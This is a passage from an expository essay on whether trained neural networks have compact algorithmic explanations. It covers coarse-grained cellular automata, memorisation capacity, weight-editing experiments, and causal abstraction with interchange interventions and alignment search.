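The match holds for every starting row. Three neighbouring cells can all be black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. If the first of the three turned black because exactly one of its neighbours was black, checking the cases shows that the second or third must turn white. By the same reasoning, five black cells require seven one step earlier, and seven require nine. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were black at the start.

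This result shows that Marr's step from "some interactions are dropped" to "the theory is inadequate" is invalid, even when the dropped details have effects that never die out. On an otherwise white row, the blocks 000 and 010 both become a white coarse cell, but the first stays white forever, while the second starts a pattern that widens by one cell on each side at every step. Rule 128 ignores this difference and makes no errors about the coarse cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such details relevant degrees of freedom in a longer study from 2006, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. The details matter to the original system and become redundant only because of what the coarse description is about.

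Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants of those rules that swap left with right or black with white. They suspect they could have coarse-grained these too with more computing power.

The figure of 240 overstates how easy it is to find higher levels. Some of the coarse versions hardly simplify anything. With blocks of six cells, rule 110 has 64 possible block patterns, and the best reported reduction merges them into 63. Another coarse version of rule 110 is perfectly predictable but carries almost no information. The pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so if only blocks with this pattern count as black, every coarse cell is white from the first step on. A universal automaton with 14 colours, devised by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, gave a better result. One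 version of it reduces to four colours that never change, and these track the persistent structures in the original.

Cellular automata also have an advantage over networks. When cells were grouped into blocks of two, about a third of the 256 rules had a coarse version in black and white. Each block has four possible states, like a cell in a four-colour rule, but only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules had such a version. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to the low Kolmogorov complexity of the block rules, since a short program can generate each one from the original eight-bit rule. A network has different weights at every connection, and nothing guarantees that such a short program can generate its large-scale behaviour.

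Israeli and Goldenfeld could also limit their coarse descriptions to what they could predict, whereas an explanation of how a network gets from input to output has to account for the output. If the choice between two answers depends on details that the higher-level variables ignore, those variables may follow an exact law and still not explain the answer.

### When a higher level is self-contained

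*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a criterion for when a higher level can stand on its own, using software as the model. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, and the details of the electrons in the transistors make no difference.

Their definition uses an ε-machine, which groups together a process's possible histories if they give the same odds for everything that could happen next. Each group is a state of the machine, and what happens next determines which state follows. The ε-machine is the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as its full history does.

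A detailed process and its coarse-grained version each have an ε-machine. Rosas and colleagues call the coarse version computationally closed if merging states of the detailed machine gives the coarse machine:

E′ₜ = f*(Eₜ)

Here Eₜ is the state of the detailed machine at time t, E′ₜ is the state of the coarse machine, and f* is a fixed rule for merging states. When this holds, coarse-graining the data and then building a machine gives the same result as building the detailed machine and then merging its states.

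One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of n molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. A detailed description specifies the chamber of every molecule. The coarse description is the number z in the first chamber, which falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. With 40 molecules, there are about 1.1 trillion detailed states and only 41 coarse ones. If 30 molecules are in the first chamber and q is ½, the number falls with probability 0.375 and rises with probability 0.125. These probabilities are the same whichever 30 molecules they are, so knowing where each molecule is would not improve a prediction of the number.

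This last property is informational closure, and it is the stronger condition. Rosas and colleagues prove that it implies computational closure whenever the coarse description depends only on the present detailed state. The converse is false, as a process with four states shows. States 1 and 2 count as A, and states 3 and 4 count as B. The process always moves from 1 or 3 to a random A state, and from 2 or 4 to a random B state. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like coin tosses. Its ε-machine has a single state, which is the result of merging all the states of the detailed machine, so the coarse level is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed, because anyone who knew the detailed state could predict the next letter every time. An explanation meant to replace the lower level needs informational closure too.

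Rosas and colleagues show that a kind of neural network can meet both conditions. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its units, each of which is either on (+1) or off (−1). The weight between two units is the average, over the number of units, of how the stored patterns pair them:

wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σ pᵢpⱼ

where the sum runs over the patterns, and pᵢ is the value of unit i in a pattern. For each pattern, let Z be its overlap with the network's current state, which is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The total input to unit j then works out as the sum of pⱼZ over the patterns. So the overlaps alone fix the odds for every unit's next state, and with them the odds for the next overlaps.

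A network of this kind with 1,000 units and five stored patterns has a million weights, but five numbers are enough to predict how its overlaps will develop. The higher level is compact as well as closed, because the formula builds all the weights from the five patterns, which take only 5,000 bits to write down. The theory does not guarantee that training will produce weights with this structure.

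Closure is also too easy to satisfy in some cases. A description that gives every state the same label satisfies it by predicting itself perfectly, and a component of pure noise satisfies it because nothing else helps to predict the noise. Rosas and colleagues classify both as computationally trivial, since their ε-machines have only one state. They also say the theory is difficult to apply to data from large systems, because the ε-machines may be too big to estimate. Most networks also don't fit the theory as it stands, because it covers processes whose statistics stay the same over time, whereas a forward pass uses different weights at every layer. A version for forward passes would have to check whether the higher-level variables at one layer determine those at the next, as the sum of the inputs determines the output in the nine-number network.

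## The argument that learned knowledge cannot be compressed

A Hopfield network with a million weights can have a short description if it stores only five short patterns. Networks that recognise objects or play Go have learned far more from their training data, and Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this is why nobody can say how they work. Engineers can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and they understand those lines. After training, they can also inspect every weight and activation. But they can't explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

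The argument has four steps:

1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. A system that performs well in a rich domain needs a great many facts about that domain.
3. Those facts do not compress.
4. So a trained network that performs well in a rich domain has no compact description that works.

The training code does have a compact description, because the facts come from the data.

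Lillicrap and Kording base the link between understanding and compactness on experience. A short description lets practitioners vary an idea and reuse it on new problems, and so far they have not felt they understood anything without one. Some philosophers reject the link. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues note that on one view a model can explain a system even if people barely understand the model, and that what scientists find intelligible changes as they get used to it. The argument still matters to someone who thinks understanding doesn't require a compact description, because the question here is whether such a description exists.

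### Balloons, tic-tac-toe and Go

Lillicrap and Kording argue that facts do not compress, using what adults know about balloons as an example. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody could work out any of these facts from the others. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know facts like these about many of them.

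The argument also applies to skills. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games, and nobody knows a compact way to judge a position. Lillicrap and Kording think the rules of good play have a heavy tail, so any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, largely without success.

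The number of possible games is weak evidence that knowledge of how to play can't be compressed. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With enough counters, Nim has more possible games than Go, but a player can play perfectly by writing the pile sizes in binary and leaving an even number of 1s in every column. A short program could also play Go perfectly by searching every continuation, though no computer could ever finish running it. People's failure to find short usable rules is better evidence for a heavy tail, but Marr warned against relying on that kind of evidence.

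Lillicrap and Kording also reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, though they noted a possible exception. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. The 100,000 figure is now out of date, and it only reflected how far the methods of the time could shrink such networks.

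### Why not treat a network like a gas?

Physicists cannot list the state of every atom in a gas, but they can predict a great deal from its temperature and pressure. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description for the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory going back to the animal's birth.

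Interchangeable parts make a higher-level description easier to find, but they are not necessary. They help in the two-chamber gas, where only the number of molecules on each side matters. Each unit in a Hopfield network has its own weights, yet we can still use a few overlaps between the network's state and its stored patterns to predict how those overlaps will change.

Lillicrap and Kording's better reason for rejecting the analogy is that a middle-level model of the brain that performed the brain's tasks would have to contain the facts those tasks require, so it could not be compact. They apply the same standard to networks, saying that a useful intermediate language would let programmers write a powerful image recogniser or Go player without training one.

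Requiring an algorithmic-level explanation to reproduce everything a network has learned is a demanding standard. The program that searches a library catalogue of ten million records may be short, and it would be the same program if the library had ten thousand books. Someone who has read the program knows how the catalogue gets from a query to an answer. She can predict that a search for a misspelt author will find nothing if the program only looks for exact matches. She could not rebuild the catalogue without the records, but she has an algorithmic-level explanation of it.

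A compact procedure can therefore use a large store of facts. If a trained network is like the catalogue, Lillicrap and Kording are right that a complete description of it must be long, but the procedure it uses to draw on its stored facts could still be simple.

This reply works better for balloons than for Go. Knowledge about balloons consists of separate items that a procedure could look up. The heavy tail in Go consists of rules about what to do, and the procedure "find the rules that apply and follow them" explains very little without those rules. The reply also assumes that a network has a procedure separate from what it has stored, as a programmer's catalogue does, but training doesn't have to produce such a procedure.

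### Fitting without rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, doubt that networks have an algorithmic-level procedure above their matrix operations. In their view, both brains and artificial networks learn by "direct fit". A system with a huge number of adjustable parameters fits a huge number of examples, then handles each new case according to its closeness to past ones. This interpolation needs no general rule, and it works well when the examples are dense enough that most new cases are close to at least one of them. For example, the face recogniser FaceNet has 140 million parameters and trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It can recognise people who were not among them, but Hasson and colleagues expect that it would do badly on East Asian faces if it had trained only on Western ones.

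They tested the idea on a sine wave. A network with three hidden layers of 300 units, and about 180,600 weights, trained on 10,000 points of the wave between x = −5 and x = 5. It predicted new points in that range about as well as the sine function, but failed from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15. Another network learned to continue waves that cycled between 2.5 and 4.5 times a second. It succeeded at 3 and 4 cycles a second, which were not in its training data, but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

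On the direct-fit view, a network should fail outside the range of its training data. The sine experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the hidden units turn negative numbers into zero, like those in the nine-number network, the network was certain to fail there before training began. When such a network has only one input variable, the graph of its output is made of a finite number of straight pieces, so it can't keep oscillating beyond the last bend, whatever the network has learned. Failure outside a range also doesn't show that a network has no algorithm. The nine-number network has one, although it gives wrong answers when its inputs add up to a negative number. Hasson and colleagues regard any trace of a sine function inside their network as a by-product of the data. That may be how the trace arose, but the network could still be using it to compute its output.

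In another test, they gave the same network 30,000 points from a random walk, an arbitrary curve with no formula, and it fitted this curve too. A description of the network could hardly be much shorter than a description of the curve. The same architecture can therefore represent functions whether or not they follow a simple rule.

Language models show some of the predicted weakness. *MemoReason* (2026) reports that models do significantly worse on reasoning questions about invented facts than on questions with the same structure about real facts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models which learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". A fully general procedure would not have these gaps, but people also reason more easily about familiar things, so the gaps don't show that no procedure exists.

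On the other side, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) points to the growing list of new problems near the frontier of human ability that models have solved, which strict memorisation can't explain. Defenders of direct fit could answer that these problems lay between the training examples. Their prediction is hard to refute because nobody has a test for whether a mathematical problem lies between training examples that is as clear as checking whether a point on a sine wave lies between −5 and 5.

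### How much a network can store

If networks contain a store of facts, researchers can measure its size. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, and always set the person's work city to that of the employer's headquarters. The random choices, along with the pronoun, take about 48 bits per person, and no rule can shorten them. The work city adds almost nothing, because one short table of headquarters gives it for everybody.

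Models of many sizes and designs stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when trained on each fact about 1,000 times, and 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. The models could also answer questions about the people described in the training sentences, so they had not simply memorised the text.

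Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. The better a trained model predicts a string, the fewer bits are needed to encode the string using the model, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorised. As the training set grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

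The number of bits per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same method with random labels and found 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights for adjusting a finished model, and found at least 2 on one model.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the stored content takes up less than a quarter of a file with 16-bit weights. If a network has just enough capacity for the random strings it has memorized, a list of those strings is far shorter than the list of weights. So the weights are not the shortest description even of a network that has learned only facts, although the list of strings would not explain how the network finds the right continuation.

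Capacity is also small compared with the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text fills about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to generalise. One explanation they offer is that a full model can reduce its errors further only by sharing information between examples, which would push it towards general patterns.

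Newer models do not seem to store facts more compactly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could derive, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. Such a year takes about 9 bits to specify, even when it is known to lie between 1500 and 2025. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and a later release date made no detectable difference. On other tests, newer models match older ones that have far more parameters, as *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) described. Li estimates that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months and concludes that procedural skills such as reasoning can be compressed but facts cannot.

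This is good support for the claim that facts do not compress, and it suggests that skills take up less of a network than Lillicrap and Kording's argument might imply. But Li assumes, without checking inside any model, that a model's parameters divide into shares for facts, procedures and language. Also, a skill that needs fewer weights than it used to may still have no short algorithm.

### Removing what a network has memorised

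Merullo and colleagues tried to separate memorised content from the rest of a network by editing its weights. If a network has memorised a passage, small changes to certain combinations of weights sharply raise its loss on that passage, meaning that it predicts the passage much worse. Each memorised passage depends on different combinations, so changing these has little effect on the average loss over many texts, while changing combinations that many texts share has a larger effect. They therefore ranked the components of the weight matrices by how strongly the average loss curves when they change, and removed the components for which it curved least.

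They edited three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

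The edited model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

The edit damaged arithmetic, which should have survived if the edit had removed stored knowledge and kept procedures. On one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the original model may have memorised sums, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. The edit also affected some facts more than others. The model's accuracy on the chief executives of companies, among the rarer facts in the test, fell by 78%, while its accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. The edit seems to separate widely used components from narrowly used ones, a distinction that only roughly matches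 the one between procedures and facts. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

The separation was cleaner in an image classifier. A tenth of its training images had random labels, which it could only memorise. The edit cut the share of these images that it gave their random label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This network apparently held something like a general rule and a removable list of exceptions.

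Later work has not settled whether language models are built this way. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) assumes that facts and reasoning share the same weights. *Beyond Fixed Directions* accepts that a single direction in a model's activations can separate inputs that call for reasoning from those that call for recall, but asks whether that direction stays the same after further training. Even a stable direction would show only that the model distinguishes the two kinds of input, since the same components might still process both.

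Engineers can also build the separation into a model. *Co-LMLM* (2026) trains a language model to fetch facts from an external index while it writes. *KARLA* (2026) describes an earlier design in which training ignores the model's errors on the facts it fetches, so the model learns to look them up and isn't trained to memorise them. Much of the store can therefore sit outside the network, although the matrices that remain would still need to be explained.

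### Smaller networks

Engineers can shrink a trained network in several ways. Pruning sets many of its weights to zero, quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate it. These techniques can work very well. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, after quantisation to 2.51 bits per weight. The quantised model averaged 84.8% on three reasoning tests, against 83.1% for the original.

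This shows that the original weights took more space than the task required. But the quantised model has the same layers and performs the same steps with less precise numbers, and it still fills about 210 gigabytes. Pruning removes terms from the sums but leaves the purpose of the sums unexplained. A distilled network is another trained network that needs explaining, and it may not work the same way as the one it imitates. A smaller network is no more algorithmic than a larger one, so its size only sets an upper limit on how long a description has to be. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar point about the compressed ImageNet networks, which people could not understand either.

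Compression might still reveal whether facts and procedures are separate, if it damaged one before the other, but the results conflict. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) reports that pruning more than 30% of the weights hurt models' recall of facts, but that they could still learn from examples in the prompt after losing 60–70%. In *UniComp*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found the opposite. After one method pruned half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests and 40% of its score on reasoning tests.

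Part of the conflict probably comes from the tests. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* were multiple-choice, so a model could pass by recognising an answer it could no longer produce. Reasoning tests require many correct steps in a row, so a small loss of reliability at each step can cause a large drop in the score. A model left 97% reliable at each step would get through 20 steps only 54% of the time. Scores also depend on the compression method. Von Rad and colleagues improved reasoning in pruned models by up to 50% when they used reasoning examples to choose which weights to remove. A lower score after compression is therefore poor evidence about how functions are divided within a network.

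### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording expect no compact account of a trained network, so they recommend explaining how it came about through its architecture, its objective (the quantity that training improves) and its learning rule. They want neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Hasson and colleagues recommend explaining networks by the same three things, and call networks "glass boxes" because engineers specify all three and can read every weight. They compare this kind of explanation to the theory of evolution, which uses a few principles to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings but doesn't provide a simple design for any organism.

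Explaining a network by its architecture, objective and learning rule helps engineers build better networks and accounts for why networks of a certain kind succeed at all. But in an experiment that Hasson and colleagues describe, researchers trained the same network twice on the same images, once with the correct labels and once with the labels shuffled. Both times it learned nearly all the training labels, but only the version trained with correct labels could classify new images. The architecture, objective and learning rule were identical, so they can't explain the difference.

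The training data can explain what a network has learned, but Lillicrap and Kording themselves say that nobody can communicate the data in a way that people would grasp as a whole. Colaço and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether a model explains something often have different questions in mind, and that seems right here. The training recipe explains how networks come to perform well, but not which features of a photograph made a particular network classify it as a cat, or whether another network with the same score, trained from a different seed, uses the same method.

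## When a network implements an algorithm: causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides a general test of whether an algorithm matches a network's inner workings as well as its outputs. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models and compares the effect of changing a value inside the network with the effect of making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

### Causal models and interventions

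A causal model is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Running the model means starting from the inputs and computing the other variables in order. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. The variable then no longer depends on its usual causes, but the variables that depend on it are still computed from it as before.

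Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each of which is 0 or 1:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, and otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0

So C is 1 when both pairs match or neither does. Psychologists give people and animals this hierarchical-equality task with shapes or faces, because it requires recognising a relation between relations. Chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not managed it. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0. Setting B₁ to 1 without changing the inputs changes C to 1.

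A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are its inputs and units, and its mechanisms are the weighted sums and nonlinearities. Researchers can set any unit to any value, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

### Matching interventions across two models

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined when a detailed causal model L and a simpler one H are consistent. The definition uses two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H, and if one intervention extends another, their translations must do so too. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every permitted intervention i,

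τ(the state of L after i) = the state of H after ω(i)

In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Israeli and Goldenfeld required their coarse-grained automata to meet a similar condition, but with time steps instead of interventions. The original definition compares probabilities, which is unnecessary for a deterministic network.

Cholesterol research shows how a coarse model can fail. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it was harmful and others that raising it was helpful. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects, so the result of raising it depends on which kind a diet raises. A model that contains only the total therefore cannot be an exact transformation of one that contains both kinds.

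Other sums and averages work. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

z₁ = 3w₁ + w₂

z₂ = 2w₁ + 4w₂

The four weights are all different, but each input's outgoing weights add up to the same total, 5, so the average output is always five times the average input. Setting the inputs to (2, 0) gives outputs of 6 and 4, and setting them to (0, 2) gives 2 and 8, so both averages are 5. Rubenstein and colleagues identify this equal-sum condition for layers of any size. If the last weight were 5 instead of 4, the input (0, 2) would give an average of 6, and the average input would no longer determine the average output.

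Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, but the two variables are unrelated in the second. The only permitted interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, because the two variables always end up equal in both. Beckers and Halpern ruled this out by letting the translation of states determine the translation of interventions. Their stronger definitions also require every intervention on the simpler model to have a counterpart in the detailed one.

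Constructive abstraction is the version that matters most for networks. Each variable of the simpler model gets its own group of detailed variables and a function that translates the group's values into a value of that variable. The groups can't overlap, but they can leave out some detailed variables. The simpler model is a constructive abstraction if these translations make it an exact transformation. For example, Beckers and Halpern replace 99 voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. Fixing all 33 votes in a group translates into fixing its total, but fixing one person's vote has no translation, because the total could still vary. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the definition to neural networks, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction.

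### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand that their circuit abstracts. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)  h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Call it a, and let b be the sum of h₃ and h₄, the size of the difference between the last two. The second hidden layer computes max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The weights from these four units to the output are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

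y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The minus signs are essential. With +0.99, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98 instead of 0.

The translation leaves the inputs as they are. B₁ is 1 if h₁ = h₂, which happens only when both are zero, and B₂ is 1 if h₃ = h₄. C is 1 if y is zero. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. For inputs of 0 and 1, there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Sum before the last max | y | C |
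|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 |

The last column agrees with the circuit in every row, but this shows only that the outputs match. To test the network's internal computation, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, while replacing part of its internal state with the values that part has when the network runs on another input, the source.

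Let the base be (1, 0, 1, 1). Normally h₁ is 1 and the other three units in the first layer are 0, so y is 0.01 and the network's answer is "different". Let the source be (1, 1, 1, 0), on which h₁ and h₂ are both 0 and y is also 0.01. Copying these values of h₁ and h₂ into the base run makes a and b both 0, so y falls to 0 and the answer becomes "same". The circuit predicts this, because B₁ is 1 on the source and B₂ is 1 on the base. Neither input alone gives the answer "same", so the network must be combining a result about the first pair with a result about the second.

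We don't need to try every base and source, because the second layer receives only a and b from the first, and a swap can only produce one of the four combinations in the table. The circuit is therefore an exact abstraction of the network for inputs of 0 and 1. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) built a larger version that compares triangles, squares and pentagons, and checked the interventions by computer. Its 81 possible inputs give 531,441 ways to choose one base and two sources.

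The internal test can rule out a circuit even when its outputs are right. For example, a rival circuit compares the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, and then compares the two results. When each input is 0 or 1, its output matches the original circuit's in all 16 cases, because both output 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even. But the rival cannot be a constructive abstraction of this network. Every hidden unit is 0 on both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), although the first and third inputs are equal in one case and different in the other. So no group of hidden units can represent the rival's first comparison.

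The network also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1, and for these it can fail to match the original circuit. Suppose the numbers in the first pair differ by 1 and those in the second by 0.004. Both pairs differ, so the correct answer is "same", but the network computes 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004, which is about 0.002, and outputs "different". It makes this mistake whenever the smaller difference is above zero but less than 1/199, or about 0.5%, of the larger. Moving the weight of −0.99 closer to −1 would shrink the range of errors, but it would also shrink the 0.01 that marks a correct "different", which would reach zero at exactly −1.

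### Why trained networks need new variables

Training rarely produces units as tidy as these. Smolensky and other connectionists found in the 1980s that trained networks tend to use distributed representations, in which many units together encode each piece of information and each unit helps encode many pieces. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the hierarchical-equality task. They found no groups of units that matched the circuit's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the coordinates used to describe a hidden layer.

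A small example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows what a rotation does. A network receives two inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is 1 if 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ equals 2, because this weighted sum undoes the tilt and adds the inputs. Suppose an investigator wants to replace the first input of the base (0, 1) with the 1 from the source (1, 1), which should change the output to 1. Copying only y₁ from the source gives a sum of about 2.20, so the output stays at 0. Copying only y₂ also fails, because each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. But if she first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, each coordinate contains only one input, and the values are 0 and 1. She can then replace the 0 with 1, rotate the result forward again and let the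 network continue. The sum is now exactly 2, and the output is 1.

An alignment map is the function that re-expresses the network's internal state in new variables. It must be invertible so that the new variables keep all the information in the internal state and the investigator can convert them back to activations after the swap.

Researchers who restrict alignment maps to rotations assume that networks store information linearly. The activations of a layer with 1,000 units can be seen as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network encodes each piece of information along a direction in this space, or in a flat subspace that a few directions span. A weighted sum of activations is then enough to read it. This assumption is reasonable, since the next layer also starts by taking weighted sums.

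Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that located variables in this way for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and game playing. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, but the studies assumed linearity and searched only for linear encodings, which weakens the evidence that such variables are always encoded linearly. Exceptions are known in small networks. For example, recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can use "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its length gives the symbol's position. Two symbols in different positions can then lie along the same line, and no rotation separates them.

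### How distributed alignment search works

A layer with hundreds of units has too many possible rotations to try one by one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation from examples. Earlier methods searched by brute force and could only match each variable to a separate set of units.

The investigator first chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables. The search then repeats these steps:

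1. Pick a base input and a source input, and run the algorithm to see what it outputs when one of its variables takes its value from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, and rotate both sets of activations.
3. Copy the coordinates reserved for that variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation slightly to bring them closer.

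The adjustment uses gradient descent, which is also used to train networks, but here the network's weights stay fixed and only the rotation changes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, and applies it to Alpaca, a language model.

The search uses the algorithm's answers to learn a rotation, so the rotation could work on the training examples and fail elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to test it on inputs outside the training set.

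### What a score of 90% means

The usual measure of success is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Causal abstraction can distinguish between algorithms that accuracy alone cannot. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the hierarchical-equality task and tested three algorithms for solving it at three hidden layers. Without interventions, all the networks were right more than 99% of the time. The first algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then combines the two results. The second compares only the first pair, then gets the answer from that result and the remaining two objects in a single step. The third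 copies the first object and does everything else in one step. When the alignment maps were rotations, the scores of the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the separate comparisons are easier to find before the network combines them. The copying algorithm scored around 50% in every layer, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a more powerful alignment map would raise this score.

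If a rotation scores 90% for the variable B₁, copying a few coordinates changes the network's answer as the algorithm predicts nine times out of ten, on inputs like those in the test. This is better evidence than a correlation between the coordinates and B₁, because a network may contain information it never uses. It can also help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which causal variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Turkish lira.

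How impressive 90% is depends on the test pairs. If the base and source have the same value of B₁, the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing passes. For a network that always answers correctly, a useless rotation would score 50% if the base and source agreed on B₁ in half the pairs, and 80% if they agreed in four out of five. So 90% would be strong evidence in the first case and much weaker evidence in the second.

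An average also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. The hand-built network scores 100% on inputs of 0 and 1, but it is always wrong on inputs where one pair differs by 1 and the other by 0.001. A test with 90% of its inputs from the first group and 10% from the second would give a score of about 90% if the swaps preserved those proportions. This network's failures would follow a simple rule, whereas another network with the same score might fail at random.

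A score of 90% also does not mean that the algorithm accounts for 90% of the network. The measure checks only outputs, and the swaps use only internal states that some input produces. If an explanation is judged by its description length, a rule that fails one time in ten may need a list of corrections longer than the weights. The score also depends on which alignment maps are allowed, since even an untrained network can score above 80% with flexible enough maps.

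### A definition of implementation

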